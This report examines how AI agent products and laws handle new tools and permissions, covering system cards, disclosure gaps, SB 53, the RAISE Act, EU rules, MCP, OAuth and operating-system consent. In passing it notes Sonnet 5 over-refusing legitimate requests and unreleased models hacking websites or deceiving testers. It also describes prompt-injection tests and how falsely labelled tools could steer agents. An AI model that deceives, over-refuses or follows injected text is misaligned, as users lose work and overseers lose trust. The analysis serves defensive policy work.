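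OpenAI referred readers to the main card for biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities, since dots use the same model, but it did check whether its misuse safeguards worked similarly in the new harness. They blocked 92% of attempts at exploit development and security attack exercises in both dots and Codex. For high-risk cyber activity, they blocked 87.5% in dots and 85% in the baseline.

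The appendix covers the product as OpenAI launched it. It includes attempts to divert payments but not Wallet or password-manager sign-in, which came later. OpenAI also introduced automations triggered by connected apps on 29 September, but the change log for that day mentions only dots.

### Anthropic's cards

Anthropic's system cards include tests of particular kinds of agent. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic tested malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, automated influence campaigns, and resistance to prompt injection. Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. In Claude Code, it refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably, but also refused more requests it should have accepted.

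The system card for Opus 5 includes a test of attacks on browser agents, which failed in all 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by Gray Swan, a security company, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result is for Anthropic's own software, so another company's browser agent built on Opus 5 without the same protections might not do as well.

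Anthropic also said, in an article on browser security, that improved resistance to prompt injection had informed its decision to move Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude use the browser, from a research preview to a beta for everyone on the Max plan. Someone who read only Anthropic's system cards could have missed this explicit link between test results and a wider release.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two configurations. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces the next version with the same arrangement. Fable is open to everyone, and Mythos is available to organizations that apply. The configurations differ in what the model will help with, not in which tools it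 can call, so two customers with the same tools and approval rules could get different results from the same request.

The system card for version 5.2 has a section on prompt injection in its chapter on agentic safety, according to the table of contents shown in Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic released the models on 9 November, the same day as the Claude Code version in which mods' tool calls stopped raising permission prompts. Because tests for a system card take place before release, any that Anthropic ran in Claude Code used the old permission rule, unless it tested an unreleased version of Claude Code.

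Anthropic revises its system cards and dates the revisions. The change log for Opus 4.8 has one entry, which replaces "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in the description of a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a more substantial entry, dated two days after release. An earlier version of the card had described the initial form of the safeguards on frontier AI development. Anthropic updated the description to cover a safeguard that switches to an Opus model, and removed a footnote about the earlier safeguards that no longer applied. This shows that a developer can update a card when a safeguard changes, even if the model stays the same. The Codex card needed this kind of revision in June 2025.

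### Cards across 30 agents

OpenAI and Anthropic publish far more than most companies that sell agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, using material that was public by 31 December 2025. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, and 135 of those 240 safety fields were empty. If both counts treat empty fields the same way, safety accounts for about three in five of the gaps but fewer than one in five of the fields.

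The gaps were largest among agents for businesses:

| Type of agent | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|
| Business platforms | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat assistants and similar agents | 42 of 96 (44%) |

An empty field means the researchers found no public information, though the company may still have done testing. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The index predates dots, auto mode and every 2026 card discussed here, so it is better evidence of the range of practice at the end of 2025 than of any company's current disclosure.

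Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and third-party testing for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. They found published capability test scores for nine, often without any safety results. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields.

The four agents with their own cards were ChatGPT's agent mode, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which operates a computer's interface. However, a case study in the same paper describes only ChatGPT's agent and Google's as having a dedicated card. Staufer and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they may have left out cards attached to a model's documentation, as the first Codex card was. Both counts are small, and the discrepancy shows that there is no settled definition of a card for an agent.

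Disclosure also varied by country. Five of the agents came from companies incorporated in China, and the researchers found a published safety framework from only one of those companies, Z.ai. Two native Chinese speakers checked for documents available only in Mandarin. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had public information in just one of the eight safety fields. Some Chinese agents had research papers, but these focused on how well the agents could use a computer. The researchers cautioned that Chinese companies may meet safety standards without documenting this publicly.

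Existing transparency projects mostly cover subjects other than agents. Staufer and colleagues list the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which assesses the developers of general-purpose models, among several databases about AI systems. They knew of no comparable framework for documenting agents apart from their own index and its 2024 predecessor. A developer could therefore be open about how it built a model but publish little about the tools in a product that uses it.

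### Whether a model's card is enough

Developers have good reasons to write system cards about models rather than products. One model may run in dozens of products, and repeating every test for each would be slow and expensive. A model's ability to help design a weapon depends largely on its knowledge, which doesn't change when someone connects a calendar. OpenAI also runs many tests without the product's safeguards to check whether the model's own behaviour is acceptable. It regards the model's alignment as the main protection against misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer.

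Some of the dots results support this approach. Astra had similarly low rates of severe misalignment in dots and Codex. It also followed none of the instructions on the message board in the dots harness, much as in Codex. If results had varied widely between the products, the main card would have been a poor guide to either. The workplace comparison doesn't test the model alone, though, because each product used its own confirmation policy.

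Developers also update some tools too often to prepare a full system card for each version. Claude Code, for example, sometimes has a new version almost every day. Transparency laws that require reports on models give developers another reason to organize their cards by model.

Staufer and colleagues argue that model-only documentation can give regulators and buyers false assurance, because an agent's safety-relevant behaviour depends on its planning, tools, memory and policies as well as the model's capabilities. They recommend evaluating each agent with the tools it actually uses.

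Trajectory Labs' test for Anthropic strongly supports this, because attacks on the same OpenAI model in Codex succeeded more than three times as often with full access as with Auto-review. A card reporting only one of those rates would have misled anyone using the other setting. The dots red-teaming also supports this, since OpenAI addressed the weaknesses by rewriting the confirmation policy.

Responsibility is harder to assign when different companies make the model and the product. HubSpot's Breeze agents use OpenAI's models, but HubSpot provides the tools and its customers choose many of the settings. OpenAI doesn't control those tools, so it can't list them in a model card, while HubSpot can't fully inspect the model and may not see how each customer uses the agent. Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot had commissioned a security test of Breeze, but that the public information included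 neither the method nor the results.

The dots appendix is a reasonable compromise for a company that makes both the model and the product. OpenAI relied on the main card for the model's knowledge, repeated tests that the new product might affect, and designed new ones for work that continues over time. The appendix would have been more useful if it had included the confirmation policy and a list of permitted operations. An appendix on this scale is practical for a major launch, but probably not for a new action in one connected app. For a change that small, the company could at least add a dated line to the card's log stating whether the existing tests included the new action.

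## What transparency laws require when tools change

Neither California's AI transparency law nor the European Union's clearly requires a developer to tell the public when an existing product gains a tool. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's. All three focus on models, so a developer can often add a tool without triggering the duties that come with a new model. Consumer-protection and data-protection laws do apply to products, but few of their rules set a deadline for announcing a change.

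A hypothetical case shows how the laws differ. A large developer sells an assistant that can read a user's email and draft replies. After an update, the assistant can also send email from the user's account without asking first. This ability is on for everyone who has connected a mailbox. The model is unchanged. In the notation used earlier, *r* for sending falls from 3 to 0.

The table gives the most likely answer under each law. The Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the Act's rules for models.

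| Law | Must the developer disclose the email power? | To whom | How soon | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | The public, if at all | By the time of release | Whether a new tool makes a model "substantially modified" |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not before 2027, and probably not after | The public, if at all | Probably as in California | The same, plus any rules the regulator writes |
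| EU Code of Practice | Only if it undermines the case that the model is safe enough, or a six-monthly update is due | The AI Office | Before release, or within a reasonable time | Whether a new tool is a change "to a model" |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only for uses such as recruitment | Organizations that use the system | No duty until December 2027 at the earliest | Whether the assistant counts as high-risk |
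| EU consumer contract law | Probably yes | Consumers | In advance if the change harms their use of the service | Whether a release note is enough |
| EU data-protection law | Only if sending is a new purpose | People whose data it uses | Before the new use | Who has to give the notice |
| US consumer-protection law | No fixed notice, but silence may be deceptive | Consumers | No set deadline | Whether the omission misleads people |

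### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A system card can serve as the report. The law defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

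The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The report does not have to list the model's tools. Even if the email update triggered a new report, the developer might have to mention sending email only as an intended use.

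The statute doesn't define "substantially modified", and large developers help decide when a modification requires a new report. The statute requires each of them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough.

There is a reasonable argument that a tool could count. The statute defines an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, and an assistant's tools are arguably part of that system. The risks covered also include cyberattacks and theft that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which depend partly on what the model can access.

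The narrower reading is stronger. A frontier model is one trained on broad data with a certain amount of computing power, including any used for later fine-tuning and "other material modifications". Connecting a mailbox involves no training and doesn't change the model's parameters, so on this reading the developer in the invented case owes no new report.

A more dangerous tool might lead to a different answer. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with both SB 53 and the EU Code, the highest tier of biological risk includes a model that someone can connect to laboratory equipment to produce a biological threat without human intervention. If connecting such equipment moved an unchanged model into that tier, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that nothing substantial had changed. SB 53 requires large developers to address when a model is "substantially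 modified", but the framework contains no test for this, so outsiders can't use it to predict which tools would prompt a report.

SB 53 also gives a large developer 30 days after a material modification to its framework to publish the new version and a justification. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that the statute doesn't define "material modification" either. Adding an email tool would not normally change the framework, so this deadline wouldn't help users.

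The ban on false statements could matter more. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. If the developer had stated in a system card that its assistant could not send messages, and had relied on this to rule out automated fraud on a huge scale, the update would make that statement untrue. It is unclear whether leaving an old card online counts as making a statement, and the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The outdated sentence about internet access in the first Codex card raises a similar problem, though OpenAI published that card before SB 53 took effect and the risks it addressed were mostly well short of catastrophic.

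SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Developers must report only a short list of severe incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, normally within 15 days. If the assistant emailed a user's tax return to a stranger, SB 53 would not require the developer to report it. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

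National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) describes the same duties as being in effect in July. A federal law might leave the status of new tools just as uncertain. The one Anthropic proposed when it announced its SB 53 framework would require developers to publish system cards at deployment and update them "if models are substantially modified", which doesn't settle whether adding a tool counts.

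### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it closely follows California's SB 53 but differs on incidents, ownership disclosures, penalties and oversight. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that both laws now cover the same models.

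New York will also require a transparency report. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* lists required contents similar to California's, including the release date, languages and types of output. If New York requires a report under the same conditions as California, the email update would probably not need one. A developer that released the update in December 2026 would have no duty under the Act.

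For tools, the biggest difference between the New York and California laws may come later, through rulemaking. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write rules as well as enforce the Act. Those rules could specify when a new tool calls for disclosure. California's law gives no agency a comparable role in deciding what counts as a substantial modification.

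New York also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state could therefore learn sooner about serious harm from a new tool, but the deadline wouldn't give it earlier notice of the tool itself.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build with them. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules a year later, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

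The basic documentation covers the tasks a model can perform, the kinds of systems it can be built into and its acceptable uses. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* explains that developers must keep this documentation current and provide it to the AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on the model. Under the Code, those companies can request further information and should normally get it within 14 days. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the Code only encourages developers to consider making the documentation public.

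None of this helps much in the email case. The developer makes both the model and the assistant, so there is no outside company to inform. The documentation may not need to change if it already describes the model as suitable for email assistants.

The Code has stricter commitments for the most advanced models, which could pose what the Act calls systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

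Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put such a model on the market. According to the Code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the report must include:

- assumptions about how people would use the model and build it into AI systems
- the tests, their results, and how the testers drew out the model's abilities
- safety measures, with their limitations

If the developer in the invented case had assumed in its report that a person would send every message, the update would make that assumption false. Under the Code, the developer must update the report when there are reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's systemic risks "has been materially undermined", so a false assumption alone doesn't require a new report. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do) through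 "access to additional tools". SB 53 has no such reference to tools.

Letting one assistant send email probably wouldn't undermine the justification for a whole model. It might if the assistant had access to millions of mailboxes and the developer had relied on human senders to prevent mass phishing or propaganda. The developer is the first to judge whether the justification still holds, and users may never see that judgement.

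The deadline for an update is also unclear. A developer that deliberately changes "a model" must finish the risk assessment and the updated report before putting the change on the market. In other cases, it has a reasonable time after learning of the problem. Adding the email tool is a deliberate change, but to the product around the model. The introduction to the safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), limits the chapter to developers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems", which favours the looser deadline. But the stricter deadline makes more sense for a tool that the developer adds itself, because the Code also treats access to tools as a change in the model's affordances, and a developer planning a launch can assess that change in advance.

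A less significant tool may still prompt a later update. Signatories to the Code must normally give the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed, but even an immaterial change rules out this exemption. Giving a model the power to send email arguably changes its affordances, in which case the developer could not rely on the exemption. It could still skip the update if it planned to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model met the Code's test for being similarly safe to an earlier one.

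OpenAI describes this commitment more narrowly in its framework. It considers the six-monthly update unnecessary if a model's "capabilities have not materially changed", and doesn't mention affordances. Its examples of reasons for an earlier update include integrations that materially increase risk, but not additional tools. The framework is a public summary, so OpenAI may follow the Code's fuller wording internally. But if the framework is taken literally, OpenAI could add an email tool and skip an update that the Code would require.

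Once a developer has confirmed an update, it has five business days to give the AI Office access to the updated report. The AI Office can allow up to 15 business days if the developer is acting in good faith and provides an interim report without delay. The updated report must have a changelog with a version number, the date and the reasons for the update. That is close to what an outside researcher would want, but the full report goes to the AI Office, and signatories commit only to publishing summaries "as necessary".

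### High-risk systems in the EU

Some uses of AI make a product a high-risk system under the AI Act. The provider must then keep technical documentation up to date and give the organizations that use the system instructions covering its purpose, abilities, limitations and human oversight. These duties apply to the whole system, so they apply much more directly to a new tool than the duties on models do.

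They are not yet in force. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) described as in force on 29 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services
- 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that other EU laws already regulate

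An ordinary email assistant is unlikely to qualify as high-risk under the EU AI Act, but one that ranks job applicants and sends rejections might. From December 2027, its provider would have a strong reason to tell employers that the system can now send email, because employers would need to know where a person should step in. An employer using the same assistant for routine correspondence would not get that protection.

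A different transparency rule, on marking AI-generated content, started earlier. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the date by which providers of older systems that generate synthetic text must comply with this rule, Article 50(2) of the Act. The rule may affect the emails that the assistant writes, but it doesn't require the developer to tell users that the assistant can send them.

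### Consumer and data-protection law

The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 comes closest to directly requiring companies to tell users about changes. Under Article 19, a company that supplies a digital service over time may change it beyond what the contract requires only if it meets several conditions, including clearly informing the consumer. If the change harms the consumer's use in more than a minor way, the company must give notice reasonably in advance, and the consumer can usually end the contract.

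The email power would probably count as such a change for a consumer in the EU. The developer could argue that it improves the service, in which case the notice has no fixed deadline. It is also unclear whether a release-notes entry counts as informing a consumer who never visits the page. A message inside the assistant would be much safer. The directive doesn't protect business customers.

US federal law has no equivalent general duty to announce changes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which can include leaving out an important fact. If the developer still advertised that users approve every email, the FTC would have a strong case. If the developer had made no promise about approval and announced the update only in its release notes, the FTC would have to show that the silence was likely to mislead reasonable users about something that mattered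 to them.

The FTC is already examining AI companies' safeguards and public statements. It sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to a person familiar with the inquiry cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguarding practices, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The inquiry followed incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Curi doesn't mention notices about new tools, and a subpoena only requests evidence; it doesn't establish that a company broke the law.

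On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. The suit concerns safety claims rather than permissions, but it shows that states are also willing to use general consumer law against AI companies.

Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, an organization that collected someone's data for one purpose must inform them before using it for another. If an email assistant that drafts messages gains permission to send them, the developer could argue that both serve the same purpose, helping with email. A regulator might disagree, since sending, unlike drafting, passes information to other people.

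For a work account, the employer often decides how the assistant uses personal data, and the developer acts on the employer's instructions. The employer may then have the duty to inform employees. It can meet that duty only if it knows about the update, and the developer's release notes may be its only source of that information.

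## How apps and tool servers declare new permissions

Release notes list a permission change only if someone at the developer writes an entry for it. Some permission changes instead reach a product as data, for example when an outside server publishes a new list of tools or a service refuses a request until the user approves wider access. Software can compare this data with an earlier copy and block anything new until a person accepts it. Browsers and phones have done this for years, and some AI products now do too.

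### How a server lists its tools

Many connected apps reach ChatGPT and Claude through MCP, the open standard for offering tools to AI products. The company behind the outside service usually runs the server, and the AI product acts as its client. The working draft of the Model Context Protocol specification sets out how they communicate:

1. The server declares that it offers tools, and whether it will send a signal when its list of tools changes.
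2. The client requests the list. For each tool, the server returns a name, a definition of the inputs and, optionally, a description and labels for the tool's behaviour.
3. The product passes the tools to the model.
4. If the list changes, the server should signal this to every client that has subscribed to such signals.
5. The client can then request the list again.

The signal means only that the list has changed, so the client has to compare the new list with a saved copy of the old one to find out what is different. The standard definition of a tool has no field for a version number, a date or a reason for the change, so a client that kept no copy can't reconstruct the earlier permissions.

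Clients can also learn of a change late. In the version of MCP released on 28 July 2026, clients opt in to each type of signal, and servers indicate how long a client may reuse a stored list (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). A client that relies on its stored list could miss a new tool until that period ends.

The list can also differ between people, because a server may return only the tools that a user's authorization permits. An administrator who checks the list from their own account could miss tools that a colleague has.

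### Labels that a product can't take on trust

MCP has four labels for a tool's behaviour. If a server leaves one out, the client should assume the riskier answer.

| Label | Question it answers | Assumption if missing | What a client might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation for a read-only tool |
| `destructiveHint` | Could its changes destroy something? | Yes | Show a warning before a destructive action |
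| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry a safe call after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | Yes | Check the result for untrustworthy content |

These assumptions are cautious, but according to a March 2026 article on the Model Context Protocol blog, many servers have no labels and clients vary in how strictly they apply the assumptions.

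A server's operator can also label a tool falsely, for example by marking a file-deletion tool as read-only. If the client skips confirmation for read-only tools, *r* for deletion falls from 2 to 0, even though neither the user nor the AI company has changed an approval rule. The specification therefore requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

MCP's designers disagreed about whether labels were worth having if clients couldn't trust them. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, asked how a client could use such a label. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. The designers settled on calling every label a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

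That works well for a company that runs its own servers and knows who wrote the labels. However, most clients treat every server the user installs as trusted, so they also rely on any labels its operator adds later.

Even accurate labels can't show the risk of a combination of tools. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, read text from strangers and send information out. A tool that searches email may be reasonably safe until the user connects another server that lets the agent send information out. Nothing in the new server's tool list would indicate that the agent now has all three abilities.

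By March 2026, contributors had made five proposals for new labels or related features, including one from GitHub and OpenAI about the trustworthiness and sensitivity of data. At that time, no MCP client displayed the existing labels in its approval prompts, so a person deciding whether to approve an action couldn't see what the server's operator had declared about it.

A product can limit the damage from a false label by assessing actions itself. OpenAI does this for ChatGPT, which may refuse an action instead of asking the user about it.

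### When a tool changes after approval

Suppose an administrator approves a tool that adds comments to support tickets. A month later, the server's operator lets the same tool close tickets. If the approval is attached to the tool's name, it now covers an operation that nobody at the company reviewed.

A new description can change the model's behavior even if the tool works as before, because the model uses descriptions to choose its actions. The operator may only have clarified the wording, but someone who had taken over the server could use the description to influence the model.

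ChatGPT protects company workspaces from such changes by keeping what OpenAI calls a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and inputs that an administrator approved. Later changes don't apply until an administrator refreshes the list and publishes the update. For Enterprise and Edu customers, new actions are off by default, and ChatGPT shows the old and new versions of any existing action that has changed. Most of the release notes and changelog entries discussed earlier don't show the old behaviour alongside the new.

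ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators when there is an update to review. If the server no longer matches the snapshot, the tool may still work after some changes, such as a new optional input, but other changes make it fail. The error message doesn't prompt the user to update the app or contact an administrator.

In *MCP App updates / notification*, the developer Shay-NoodleSeed reported that existing users had to reconnect the app after each new version but received no notice, so many assumed it was broken. A reply on OpenAI's forum called this a known limitation. The safeguard does hold new permissions until someone decides on them, but that person may first learn that a decision is needed from a colleague whose app has stopped working.

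When a server signals that its tools have changed, Claude Code refreshes them automatically, without a new connection. The user's permission rules still apply to new tools, but a rule that allows every tool from that server also allows the new ones immediately.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, may not act on a server's update signal during a session. Users discussed this failure in the forum thread *MCP*, and one of them considered it a breach of the standard. The same server update could therefore take effect at once in Claude Code, wait for an administrator in ChatGPT, and not reach Cursor until a later session.

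In Claude's apps, Anthropic groups the tools of each connected app into categories, such as read-only tools and tools that write or delete. Owners can set an approval rule for a single tool or a whole category. It is unclear from the help page whether a tool added later takes its category's setting. If it does, an owner who chooses "Always allow" for a category also approves any tools added to it later.

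Even a snapshot can't detect every change, because it preserves a tool's definition but not the code on the server. If the operator changes what the tool does but not its definition, the old and new snapshots will be identical.

### Fresh authorization through OAuth

A service that holds the user's data can enforce consent itself. Many do this through OAuth, a standard that lets someone give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The access comes in scopes, such as permission to read a calendar. Authorization is optional in MCP, but the Model Context Protocol draft describes how a product that uses it can obtain wider access partway through a task:

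1. The product calls a tool with the credential it already has.
2. The server refuses because the credential's scopes are too narrow, and names the scopes that the action needs.
3. The product requests a new credential that combines the earlier scopes with the additional ones. The service can ask the user to approve this.
4. If the service grants the request, the product tries the action again.

If an AI company adds a write action that needs a new scope and forgets to announce it, the action still fails until someone authorizes that scope. The control therefore works without release notes, as long as the product handles the refusal properly. In February 2026, a Cursor user reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that the editor offered no way to approve a wider scope during a session, so they had to log out and repeat the whole consent process.

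The larger problem is that one scope can cover several actions. Google's "compose" scope for Gmail, for instance, covers both managing drafts and sending email. If the hypothetical assistant from the discussion of transparency laws already had this scope when it gained the ability to send email, Google would have no reason to ask the user anything. OAuth would work as designed, and *r* for sending would still fall from 3 to 0.

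For Microsoft apps, OpenAI gives ChatGPT administrators an unusually clear review screen that lists each Microsoft permission with the ChatGPT actions that depend on it. The screen marks some actions as "Upcoming", so administrators can review the permission before the action is available. If an organization approves the permission early, Microsoft consent is already in place when the action becomes available, and the remaining safeguard is ChatGPT's own setting for the action.

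Administrators also cannot approve the listed permissions one by one. Microsoft's confirmation screen has no separate checkboxes, so the administrator must accept or cancel the whole request. To leave out a required permission, someone must first return to ChatGPT and disable every selected action that needs it, including actions in other Microsoft apps covered by the same request.

Changing ChatGPT's policy on future actions doesn't withdraw access that the organization has already granted to OpenAI at the provider. The option to disable new actions leaves existing ones on, and some apps have no controls for individual actions. An administrator who wants to reverse an expansion of permissions may therefore need to change settings at both OpenAI and the provider.

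Providers can also narrow access for every assistant at once. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports that on 24 November 2026, Google announced new controls on how AI assistants access Gmail and its other productivity apps. Business customers and developers objected that the change could make it harder to build agents that use the business data in these apps.

Google is well placed to enforce limits, because assistants can't read a mailbox that Google blocks access to. But Google also makes Gemini, which competes with them, so developers have reason to ask whether the same restrictions apply to Google's own products. Google made the announcement two days before Thanksgiving, when many American customers would have had little time to assess it.

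### Plugins that sync every day

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT Enterprise administrators import plugin marketplaces from public or private GitHub repositories. ChatGPT syncs the plugins daily, and administrators can request an update sooner. A ChatGPT plugin can combine connected apps with skills, which are instructions for particular tasks.

After the import, anyone who can change the repository can change the plugins that employees use. OpenAI's release note doesn't mention a review or version comparison before a synced change takes effect, although administrators get both when they refresh a custom MCP server's tools.

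The note is clearer about the limits. Administrators control which roles can install a plugin and which apps it can use, and settings in the repository can't override theirs. App permissions and sign-in requirements also still apply, so a synced update can't give an employee access to an app that the administrator has blocked. But it could rewrite a skill so that ChatGPT uses the permitted apps differently, for example by posting to Slack a summary that it used to show only to the user.

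On 9 September, OpenAI announced that Codex's command-line version would refresh plugin tools in existing sessions. The company mentioned this at the end of a sentence that began with the formatting of copied text. If a business uses synced plugins, a new tool might become available between two steps of the same task.

A repository keeps a better history than most release notes, because Git records who made each edit, when, and which lines changed. But if the repository is private, only people with access can read that history. Readers also have to work out for themselves whether an edited line affects permissions.

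Administrators have a less detailed record for public plugins. On 20 August, OpenAI began letting eligible Enterprise customers export the public plugin catalogue as a spreadsheet. They could compare two exports to see which plugins had been added or removed, but an export can be up to 48 hours old and omits plugins created within the workspace.

### Changes that an AI company can't announce

OpenAI and Anthropic can explain in their release notes how their products handle changes to outside tools. They can't list changes that somebody else makes without telling them, such as:

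- a new tool on a customer's private MCP server
- new behaviour behind an unchanged tool definition
- an edit to a plugin in a customer's repository
- a provider's decision to change what a scope covers

AI companies can disclose more about apps in their own directories, because they know which apps they list and often work with the provider. For example, in its notice about the March update to four apps, OpenAI warned administrators that people might see two Linear apps during the transition, the old one and a new one based on Linear's MCP server. The name "Linear" could therefore refer to two different sets of tools in the same ChatGPT account.

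Employees may depend on their administrator to tell them about new permissions. In its training material for administrators, Anthropic recommends announcing each connector as it becomes available, explaining what will and won't change, and having the person responsible for data risk approve write access separately. This advice is sensible for a connector that an administrator switches on, but it can't help with a tool that a server's operator adds later without the administrator's knowledge.

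### Chrome extensions

Chrome's browser extensions are the clearest example of renewed consent. Developers list the permissions an extension needs in a file called the manifest. Chrome shows standard warnings for the more sensitive ones, such as a warning that the extension can read the user's browsing history. Chrome normally updates extensions without asking, but if a new version would add a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permissions.

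A Chrome extension developer can't get wider access by describing it mildly, because Chrome writes the warning and enforces the permission. An MCP server's operator, however, writes both the tool and its labels, and the protocol doesn't ensure that the labels match what the tool does.

However, Chrome checks for new warnings, and one warning can cover several abilities. If an extension can already read and change data on every website, adding permission to see the addresses of open tabs triggers no new warning, because the existing one covers it. An AI agent that works across the web usually needs that broad access from the start, so its developer could later add the ability to fill in forms or make purchases without triggering a new warning.

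Companies can also make the decision for users. If an administrator force-installs an extension, Chrome automatically grants its permissions, including any that later versions request. The administrator's original choice then covers updates that nobody has seen yet, as it can with managed settings in Claude Code.

### Android apps

Android used to show an app's permissions at installation, and people had to accept all of them or do without the app. In 2014 Google organized the permissions in its Play Store into broad groups. Once a user had accepted a group, an update could add another permission from it without the user's approval. An app that could read text messages could therefore gain permission to send them.

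Android 6, released in 2015, began asking for sensitive permissions while the app was running, usually when it first needed them. Since Android 11, in 2020, people have been able to grant some permissions just once, and Android can withdraw permissions from apps they haven't used for months. If an app first needs the camera after an update, it must ask the user for permission, even if they installed it years ago.

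Android may grant an app a permission without a new prompt if the user has already approved another in the same group. Other permissions never require a prompt. Android grants internet access at installation, for instance, so it may prompt the user before an app reads their contacts but not before the app sends them to a server.

### Windows agents

Mills (2026) reports in *Windows 11 AI Consent Now Required for Agent File Access* that since December 2025, Windows 11 has required each AI agent to get its own permission before reading or writing in the user's personal folders. The user can allow access permanently, make the agent ask each time, or refuse.

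The agent features are experimental and off by default. Each agent runs under its own Windows account in a separate, logged session, so an administrator can distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. This makes one of the six permission fields, the authority used, much clearer than when an assistant acts through the employee's own account.

The resource field is less precise. One permission covers six folders: Desktop, Documents, Downloads, Music, Pictures and Videos. A person who wants an agent to sort holiday photos must also give it access to any tax documents kept in the other folders. Microsoft has indicated that it may offer narrower choices. Separate controls already cover some system apps, so a user can let an agent change Windows settings without giving it access to personal files.

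### The macOS 27.3 beta

Apple started from an even broader permission. macOS has required consent for access to files since version 10.15, released in 2019, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. But in macOS 27.2, a single switch called "Device Control and Data Access" let an app read and send email, edit contacts, record the screen and control any other app, among other things.

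In the 27.3 beta, Apple split that switch in two. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes a 9to5Mac report that one part, Accessibility, is for assistive technology. The other, "System and App Protection Override", is for apps that automate tasks or control other apps. Users can choose which apps an automation tool may control, such as Mail but not Messages. In that example, users choose apps rather than operations, so an agent with access to Mail could presumably both read and send email.

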